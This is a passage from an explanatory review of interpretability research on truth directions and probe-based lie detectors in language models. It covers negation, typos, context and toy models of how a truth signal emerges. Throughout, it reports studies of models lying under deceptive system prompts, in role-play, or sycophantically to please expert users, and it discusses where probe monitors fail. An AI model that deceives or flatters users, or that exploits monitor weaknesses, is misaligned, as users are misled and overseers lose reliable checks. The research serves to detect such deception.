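The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests with Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.988 with the two Gemma models. The researchers acknowledge that this is not very surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from exactly these properties. The answers of their conspiracy theorists and other characters are a fairer test, since the training data contains nothing like them. In this test, the researchers put the true answer and the character's false answer after the same description of the character, so the description could not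 indicate which answer was true.

Here the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, against 0.885 for an otherwise similar chat probe that was not trained on the forced wrong answers. A version without the chemical symbols did equally well, so the extra topic does not explain the gain. The new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Its lowest score was 0.693, on Gemma 3, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Fictional characters were generally the hardest, perhaps because the models' training data includes so much text about their worlds.

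A probe can pass all three tests and still fail with these characters. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description. Something other than the three properties must have caused the failure. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that their own probe could fail for similar reasons in other settings.

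### Typos, odd word order and translation

In the tests described so far, researchers changed which of two answers was more likely, whereas Haller and colleagues changed how familiar both were. They added up to five character errors to each statement, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into "Yoda speak" ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them. For each altered set, they measured the average perplexity and trained new probes, so a failure can't be due to training the probes only on clean text.

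They then fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as perplexity rises. The table shows the slopes for two Llama 3.1 models. True-False is the set of simple statements from Azaria and Mitchell, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and MMLU consists of exam questions. In the last three, each statement is a question paired with one of its possible answers.

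| Model and method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| 8B, non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| 70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| 70B, non-linear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| 70B, P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

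Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but with a single predictor the usual standardized slope can't go below −1, so it is safest to interpret only the slopes' signs and rough relative sizes.

Separability fell in nearly all the Llama and OLMo models tested, but much less in Gemma 3. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma had a slope of only −0.07 for the non-linear probe on True-False. A flat slope can indicate robustness, but it can also occur when a probe starts close to chance and has little room to get worse. On the virology questions in MMLU, for example, the 8B Llama had a slope of −0.05, but its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original text.

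Translation barely changed the average perplexity but lowered AUROC more than expected from the other changes, so perplexity can't be the whole explanation. A sentence can be ordinary French and still express a fact that the model mostly read about in English. The translation program may also have introduced errors.

Negation was the other exception, leaving perplexity and the probes' AUROC about the same while P(True) got worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar gap between probes and answers. In six base models, probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but several of the models answered poorly until further training corrected this.

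Haller and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the representations handle negation well. But they trained a separate probe on the negated statements, which allows another explanation. If every sentence contains "not", a probe can succeed by labelling closely associated names false, even if the representations contain no signal that combines the association with the negation. Training one probe on statements with and without "not", as Marks and Tegmark did, rules out this explanation.

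### How truth can be readable only in familiar text

It may seem odd that a signal can be distinct from likelihood and still depend on it. But likelihood can affect how strong a signal is without affecting which way it points. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

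where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A gap of three standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.98, and a gap of one gives 0.76. If typos shrink the gap from three to one, the probe gets much worse, even though true statements still tend to score higher than false ones, including false ones that are more likely.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. But the changes to the statements might instead have made them hard to understand, or even changed their meaning. A random character error can turn one atomic number into another, which makes a true statement false while it is still labeled true. Inserting punctuation every five characters splits most words into unusual tokens, so the model may no longer recognize the names.

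The researchers checked the MMLU questions that the 8B model answered correctly, and separability fell about as fast on those as on the full set. But the model had answered the original versions, so this doesn't show that it understood the altered ones.

The 70B model's own answers suggest that poor comprehension does not fully explain the probes' decline. On True-False, P(True) declined much more slowly than the probes, with a slope of −0.37 compared with −0.98 and −1.53. The model probably could not have judged the altered statements so well without understanding them. In the 8B model, P(True) declined faster than the probes on these statements, so damaged comprehension remains a good explanation there.

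Part of the trouble may be the choice of tokens and layers to probe. Haller and colleagues read only the last token of each statement, and they chose the layer using the original text. They tried six layers, none of them between the 28th and the eighth from the end, a gap that covers more than half of the 70B model's 80 layers. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a typo sharply changes the vector at the affected token, but that most of the change fades within about ten tokens, usually without altering how the model interprets the user's meaning. A typo near the end of a short statement could therefore affect a probe more than it affects the model.

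Paraphrases avoid garbled text but give mixed evidence. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction found from TruthfulQA questions. The direction's AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. The direction stayed fixed, whereas Haller and colleagues trained new probes, so the information may have survived in a form that the old direction did not capture.

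*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much more stability when it added phrases such as "To be precise" before answers to the same benchmark. In the part of the vector space that best separated right answers from wrong ones, correctness accounted for about 17 times as much variance as phrasing. Probe performance fell by 7.2 percent. But this is an easier test than rewording the answers, because the added phrases leave them unchanged.

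Asking the model to correct each altered statement before judging it would be a direct way to separate the two explanations. If the model restores the original and judges it correctly, but a probe on the altered text still fails, the problem is in the signal or in how the probe reads it. Typos may matter fairly little for an alarm that monitors a model's own writing, since sampling mostly produces text to which the model assigns high probability. Associated errors, like placing Obama's birth in Chicago, are a bigger concern because they occur in this kind of fluent text.

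## Whether there is one truth direction or many

A probe may rank true statements above false ones that are more likely as text, and still work only for certain topics, sentence forms or prompts. In that case, researchers may have found a set of narrow cues, such as whether a city matches its country or whether a sum is correct, rather than a representation of truth. The difference matters because nobody can collect labelled statements for every situation in which a model might write something false.

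Some directions separate true from false across many kinds of simple statement. They become unreliable when the model has to count or calculate in several steps, when the prompt changes, or when the model gives a wrong answer that its user favors. Researchers disagree about whether models have one truth signal mixed with local features, or many separate signals that a probe can add together.

### Why probes fail on negated statements

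Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on affirmative statements do badly on negated ones. Such a probe can do much worse than guessing, because it labels most true negated statements false and most false ones true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They model the vector of statement $j$ in topic set $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

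where $\mu_i$ is the average vector of the set, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ is the general truth direction. The direction $t_P$ also separates true from false, but it points the opposite way for negated statements.

This example sets $t_G$ to (1, 0) and $t_P$ to (0, 2) and omits the average. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction from false to true, (1, 2). The last two columns show how this probe and the general direction score four statements.

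| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Vector | Affirmative probe | General direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Berlin is the capital of France | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. If $t_P$ were only (0, 0.5), the probe would learn (1, 0.5) and correctly score the true negated statement 0.75 and the false one −0.75. So the probe ranks the false negated statement above the true one only when the polarity-dependent part is longer than the general part.

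To recover the two directions, researchers compute the average difference between true and false statements separately for affirmative sentences ($t_A$) and negated ones ($t_N$). The sum $t_A + t_N$ points along the general direction $t_G$, and the difference $t_A - t_N$ points along the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) did this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the polarity-dependent part was about 1.6 times as long as the general part.

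In the table, the contribution of $t_P$ is positive for both sentences about Germany and negative for both about France, so $t_P$ marks whether the claim would be true without the "not", rather than whether the word is present. For sentences like these, that is hard to distinguish from the association between names that Marks and Tegmark proposed, and their hypothesis leads to the same sum and difference.

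A probe can also invert without detecting anything about truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on word sequences alone and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's probes. After training on "larger than" statements, the word classifier had an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, presumably because it had learned that statements beginning with a large number tend to be true. The probe for the 13B model scored 0.07, and the one for the 70B model scored 0.55. Surface wording can therefore explain some of the inversions, but not the probes' transfer from comparisons to statements about Spanish words, where the word classifier scored only 0.49.

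Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from the two directions and trained it on simple affirmative and negated statements. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, it detected lies that a model told in realistic scenarios with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for contrast-consistent search. A reader of the summary objected that $t_G$ might itself be a mixture of features, such as ones whose sign changes between English and French. Bürger agreed that this was possible, since no one can test every change in the data, but pointed out that the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences ending in an exclamation mark.

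The general direction also keeps working after some further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it once on Qwen3-32B and applied it without refitting to 15 further-trained versions of the model. The AUROC on 200 new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. However, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the median detection rate was only 50 percent, which limits the direction's use as an alarm.

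### Truth emerges from one layer to the next

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe on every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

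This happens because the two directions' shares of the truth-related variance change across layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of that variance and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, $t_G$ became dominant and $t_P$'s share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between early and late layers and is not a universal property of truth directions. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the directions for affirmative and negated statements start out opposite and later line up.

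The result weakens the view that truth is two-dimensional, but it strengthens the case for a general direction, which becomes more prominent once the model has combined the claim with the "not". A failure on negated statements may also reflect the chosen layer more than the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which compares models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, argues that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

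### The same problem with obedience

In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, a probe fitted only on conversations where the listener is an ally can't separate the true bit from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compares this to a probe fitted only on affirmative statements, which can't separate $t_G$ from $t_P$.

However, the order across layers is reversed. In the models whose ally-only probes ended up inverted, those probes had ranked rival conversations perfectly at some earlier layer. This is probably because the prompt states the bit, so a probe can read it early, while the model has to compute the prescribed answer. With negation, the model starts from whether the names match and works out the truth later. In both cases, what a probe detects depends on what the model has computed by that layer.

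Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe can make a truth direction seem to change when it hasn't. The test used 14 versions of a system prompt telling Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, fitted on another version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On one version, both the refitted and frozen probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

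A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. The prompt in the original game states the bit, but in another version the model has to infer it by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a direction taken from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Probes could read the truth in both games, but the direction from the original did not work when the model had to infer the bit.

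### Harder statements, instructions and context

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Besides single facts, they used pairs of facts joined by "and", sums with one to three operations, and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

At layer 25, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined statements about cities. The average rose to 1.00 when the prompt began with an instruction to assess the statement. Equations and sentences about cities share almost no words, so this transfer is some of the best evidence for a shared truth signal.

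In counting, by contrast, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on the same lists. Poulis and colleagues think that models check each fact separately when there are two cities, and have to count when there are three or more. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

Some of these failures may be unrelated to the number of truth directions. If a model hasn't worked out (2 × 5) − (9/3) by the end of the equation, it has not yet judged whether the equation is true, so no probe can detect that judgment. Poulis and colleagues did not check which of the harder statements the models could judge correctly, and harder statements are also longer. The five-city lists are stronger evidence, because the score of 0.82 shows that there was a readable signal that the other probe missed.

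Asking the model to assess a statement changed the truth directions. For single facts and pairs of facts, the direction found with the question "Is the following correct?" was almost perpendicular to the one found without it, while directions found with different wordings of the question were close to each other. Refitting the probes may account for part of this difference, as it did in Jayabahu's experiment. But it can't account for all of it, because probes trained without the question lost accuracy, sharply at some layers, when Poulis and colleagues applied them unchanged to prompts with the question.

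Context has a similar effect. Schouten and colleagues found that a probe's score for a statement changes when irrelevant sentences, or even random characters, come before it. For probes trained without context on LLaMA-2-7B, relevant science facts with their letters replaced by random ones changed the score about 0.7 to 1.0 times as much as the real facts did. Random characters carry no information about the statement, so these probes must be picking up something other than truth.

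For one such probe, conclusions that followed from the facts had an average score of 0.50 on their own and 0.78 after the facts. When the prompt labeled those facts incorrect, the average was 0.59, still higher than without them. This apparent mistake is easier to defend than the previous result, because the facts really were correct. A model that relied partly on its own knowledge instead of the prompt would produce the same pattern. A version of OLMo trained to follow instructions relied more on the prompt's claims than the version without this training.

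*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work on all kinds of statements to ones that work on only one kind. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others.

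The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked a science or mathematics question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. This label is correct only if the model still believed its first answer. The model might instead have treated the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics as evidence and changed its belief. Its new answer would then be an honest mistake, which a probe that tracks the model's belief should not flag.

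For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0 under these labels, so a probe could fail this test and still detect truth. The scores were near 0.5 rather than 0, which suggests that the instruction disrupted the probes' detection of literal truth and did not simply reverse the labels.

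A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on one kind fail to find it. They also recommend a better way to compare directions. The usual cosine counts every dimension equally, although a model's vectors barely vary in most of them. Their version weights the dimensions by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

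$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The cosine weighted by variance is 0.995, because the dimension in which they disagree hardly affects their scores. Two truth directions can therefore look unrelated and still classify statements in almost the same way. This is another reason for caution about the perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found.

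The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well. The weighted cosine shows which probes agree but does not explain why they agree.

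Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The later training therefore seems to move the vectors for sycophantic answers further from those for other falsehoods. The researchers suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether the change in the vectors causes the change in behaviour.

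The researchers looked for both general and specialized directions by repeatedly fitting a probe, deleting its direction from the vectors and fitting another. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked well on every kind of statement. After deleting these and several partly shared directions, the researchers still found directions that worked on one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest. These last directions may not represent truth. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left subtle patterns in them, which a probe with thousands of dimensions could pick up on.

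The specific directions did affect answers, though only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added directions to one layer and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction also had a small effect, lowering the difference by 0.07 and the odds by about 7 percent.

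### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third label for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. They wrote these statements using invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

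Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though they could abstain when their scores were not clearly typical of either class. The researchers' own method, which has a separate probe for each of the three labels and uses every token, made fewer such mistakes and transferred better between cities, medicines and word definitions.

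Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models have a third signal and that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line. The evidence for a third signal may have a simpler explanation, since a probe could recognize "Staakess" and "Marbate" as unfamiliar names. They agree that results from invented statements need to be checked against more natural examples of missing knowledge, such as events after a model's training.

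The evidence for the second conclusion is an effective rank of 1.93 for the true and false directions, where 1 means a single line and 2 means two fully independent directions. But each direction separates one label from both of the others, which can produce a rank near 2 even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. For example, suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). The difference between the true statements and the average of the other two groups is (1.5, −1.5). The same difference for false statements is (−1.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to the first.

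The practical lesson is better supported. A truth score halfway between true and false could mean that the model is uncertain, that it has no information about the subject, or that the probe works badly on this kind of text. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

### A shared core or a sum of local cues

A probe that succeeds on many kinds of statement does not show that they share a truth signal, because a probe can add up separate signals. Suppose true and false statements about cities lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false answers to an expert user lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two kinds share no truth direction, so a probe trained on one is at chance on the other. A probe trained on both learns the direction (1, 1) and classifies all four correctly. Ying and colleagues found this pattern for sycophantic lies, and they accept that their general direction may be such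 a sum. A sum would also explain why adding the general direction did not improve the model's answers.

Transfer to kinds of statement that were absent from the training data is better evidence, since a sum of unrelated cues would be unlikely to work on them. Probes have transferred from sums to cities, from number comparisons to Spanish words, and between definitions, logic and fiction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that adding different kinds of data improved performance on new tasks much more than adding more examples did. This is consistent with the idea that variety helps a probe discard cues specific to one kind of data and keep a common signal.

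A shared core mixed with local features also explains the inversions. If each form of statement had its own unrelated truth direction, a probe for affirmative statements should score about 0.5 on negated ones, not close to 0. The steady growth of $t_G$ through the layers and the influence of random characters also fit this reading, since random characters could shift the local part of a score.

Separate signals better explain the results for the lists of five cities and for the game in which the model had to infer the bit, because the truth was readable there but not along the direction that had worked before. One of Vicidomini's results also suggests separate signals, on a small scale. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the best single direction had an AUROC of 0.638 while a full linear probe reached 0.841, a much larger gap than on the obscure facts alone.

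The evidence favours a shared core for simple statements that a model can check from memory or in one step. It is still unclear whether sycophantic answers share this core, because the only probes that detected them well were trained on examples of them. Researchers could test this by training a probe on every other kind of falsehood, including lies told in role-play, and applying it to sycophantic answers that the model rejected when asked again without the user's opinion.

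## Why training on next-word prediction could produce a truth signal

Representing truth could help a model predict text. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that represents whether a passage is reliable can better predict the rest of it. This is the usual reply to the objection that training only on text prediction would not lead a model to represent anything except which words are likely.

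Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this incentive is enough to produce a truth direction in a small transformer. It is less certain that the incentive explains the truth directions in large models, partly because there is little evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text.

### Truth as a hidden variable

Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a text that says the moon landing was a hoax. Such a text is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. Whether the first claim is true therefore affects the probability of the words that follow, even though the text never says the claim is false. A model could use a truth signal to predict later text, and that signal would still differ from the likelihood of the claim itself.

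Transformers can learn hidden variables of this kind. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. A linear map could recover the probabilities an ideal predictor would give to each state from the transformer's vectors. Truth directions also seem to come from training rather than from the probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for probes on a Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and 1.0 for the same probes on the trained model.

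### A world of subjects and attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world in which each subject $x$, such as "the capital of France", has one correct attribute $g(x)$, such as "Paris". Each training sequence contains two subject-attribute pairs, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. A hidden bit $T$ marks the sequence as truthful with probability $\rho$. In a truthful sequence, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, each attribute is drawn at random from the full set $A$, so it can still be correct by chance.

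A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute the probability

$$\Pr\bigl(y' = g(x')\bigr) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

With 100 attributes and 80 percent truthful sequences, this is 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802. If the first attribute is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the sequence is truthful:

$$\Pr\bigl(T=1 \mid y = g(x)\bigr) = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|} = \frac{0.8}{0.802} \approx 0.9975$$

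The small chance that an untruthful sequence draws the correct attribute at random adds almost nothing to this. If the first attribute is wrong, the sequence must be untruthful, so the correct second attribute is no more likely than any other.

| What the model takes into account | Probability of the correct second attribute |
|---|---|
| Only the overall share of truthful sequences | 0.802 |
| A correct first pair | 0.9975 |
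| A wrong first pair | 0.01 |

Using the first pair lowers the average surprisal of the second attribute from 1.41 to 0.93, which reduces the perplexity from 4.1 to 2.5. Ravfogel and colleagues derive the saving for a model that knows the bit outright. As the number of attributes grows, it approaches

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This is largest, at 0.69, when half the sequences are truthful. It falls to 0.06 when 99 percent are, so the incentive is weak if falsehoods are rare.

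### How a single layer detects a mismatch

The simplest model in the study has one layer, and its attention weights all the tokens so far equally. During training, the layer learned to respond to a subject by adding the correct attribute to the vector and subtracting the subject itself. It learned to respond to an attribute by adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting the attribute. Leaving out some positive weights, the first pair therefore contributes

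$$-e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y$$

where $e$ marks the part of the vector that records inputs, $u$ marks the part that predicts outputs, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. For "the capital of France" and "Paris", the terms cancel. For "the capital of France" and "Rome", all four remain, so the vector is longer.

The layer then divides the vector by its length, roughly as the rescaling step in ordinary transformers does. Suppose that each leftover term has size 2 and that the rest of the vector has length 3, including a component of size 2 for the correct second attribute. The vector's length is 3 after a true first pair. After a false one, it is 5, because the four leftover terms have a combined length of 4 and are at right angles to the rest. Division shrinks the component for the correct second attribute to 2/3 after a true pair and 2/5 after a false one. In the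 false case, "Paris" is also left over, with a component equal to that of the correct second attribute. If the model multiplies the components by 10 before applying softmax to 100 attributes, the correct one gets a probability of about 0.89 after a true pair and 0.26 after a false pair.

The same division creates the truth direction, because it leaves any component present in every vector, such as the marker for a token's position, larger after a true pair than after a false one. A linear probe can detect the difference.

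Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones before the division. At that point, a pair's vector is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so the vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe must therefore give the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones, which means it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

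### Facts come first in training

The researchers also trained models in which the attention and the token vectors could change. On data with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, where 99 percent of sequences were truthful, a one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it confidently predicted the correct second attribute even when the first pair was false.

The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began assigning lower probability to the correct attribute on false sequences. It makes sense that the direction would appear after the model had learned the facts, because a model can't detect that a statement contradicts a fact it hasn't learned.

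The direction took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer. It still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was untruthful, but not when all were truthful. The simpler model with fixed attention developed the direction even from true sequences alone, but a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair when it carries no useful information.

Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same stages when trained on English sentences about, for example, where people work. Ravfogel and colleagues paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. The experiment shows that a model can develop a truth direction for ordinary sentences when false sentences appear together. Because each model was trained on only one kind of fact, the experiment doesn't show that one direction would cover different kinds.

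### What holds in pretrained models

Llama 3 8B reacts to false context as the hypothesis predicts. The model gave the correct ending of a sentence about which language someone speaks about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false statements (the truth direction) to the vectors in layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false context. So the truth direction affects what the model writes next, at least for this kind of fact. But the experiment can't show that the direction arose because falsehoods clustered in the training data.

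The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. They put true or false statements before a final statement and measured how often the model's top choice completed the final statement correctly, how well a probe could tell true context from false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context (the difference in entropy, shown in the last column).

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty |
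|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorization rises fastest early in training, but the probe improves alongside it, so the two phases are much less distinct than in the toy model. One reason may be that new facts appear throughout a large model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that the rescaling step creates the truth direction in Pythia. The direction emerges gradually over many layers, so the model probably computes it another way.

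A model's behaviour may not develop smoothly during training either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in training and gave them examples of obviously true and obviously false claims. They then tested the copies on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. From copy to copy, the answers switched repeatedly between following what is true and following what sounds true, even late in training. Larger models were generally more stable across the study's tests. Wen and colleagues measured answers but not internal vectors, so a truth direction could have persisted even when the model stopped relying on it.

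### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of clustering in *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of articles labeled to show whether each event happened. About 2.1 percent of the events with definite labels had not happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance.

This is weak support, because the annotators relied only on the text to judge whether each event happened. If an article correctly reports that an army failed to take a city, the capture still counts as an event that did not happen. The figures therefore show that articles differ in how often they mention such events, not in how often they make false claims. Testing whether false claims cluster would require fact-checking many statements from each of many documents.

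### Inferring who is writing

In a related account, *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes an encyclopedia whose articles come from three types of author. The first type believes one set of claims, the second believes another, and the third believes both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's vector with 98 percent accuracy. Setting the network's initial state to the average for the first type made it write that type's claims 89 percent of the time.

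Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources resemble one another, for instance by writing formally, and that models learn to represent them as a group, called a persona. A model could then treat a medical agency and an encyclopedia alike, even if they never discuss the same subject.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65 percent, which was better than chance. The probe may have detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

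Further training gave stronger evidence. After Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to some of the questions, its share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 percent by an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent by human ratings. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10 percent. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the gain did not come just from practice at answering questions. But the right answer in this benchmark is often "no", and part of what Alpaca learned may have been to give that answer.

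Joshi and colleagues could control each author's truthfulness only in an artificial arithmetic dataset. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and a label on each equation named its author. When some authors were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none, a probe trained on half the operators could predict whether the model's answers would be truthful on the other half. When each author was truthful about different operators, the probe did worse and its results were much less consistent. The model had seen true answers for every operator in both cases, but only in the first did those answers consistently come from the same authors.

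The models also seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. For an operator that some authors' training equations never used, probes could read the true answer with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 percent, regardless of the author. Accuracy for an unrelated answer was below 50 percent. If large models work similarly, probes could still read a truth signal while the model writes a falsehood.

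The two accounts differ in what marks a source as truthful. Joshi's toy model can use the author's label, while Ravfogel's has no such label and must compare the first statement with what it has memorized. Real text contains both kinds of evidence.

### Sources a model should trust

Both accounts predict that the truth signal should follow the reliability of the source, which may be one reason probe scores change with context. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn which sources to trust. They trained a Pythia model on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, the first for definitions that agreed with the other training data and the second for definitions that contradicted it. When they then trained the model on new definitions,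 it learned somewhat more from those that began with the first string.

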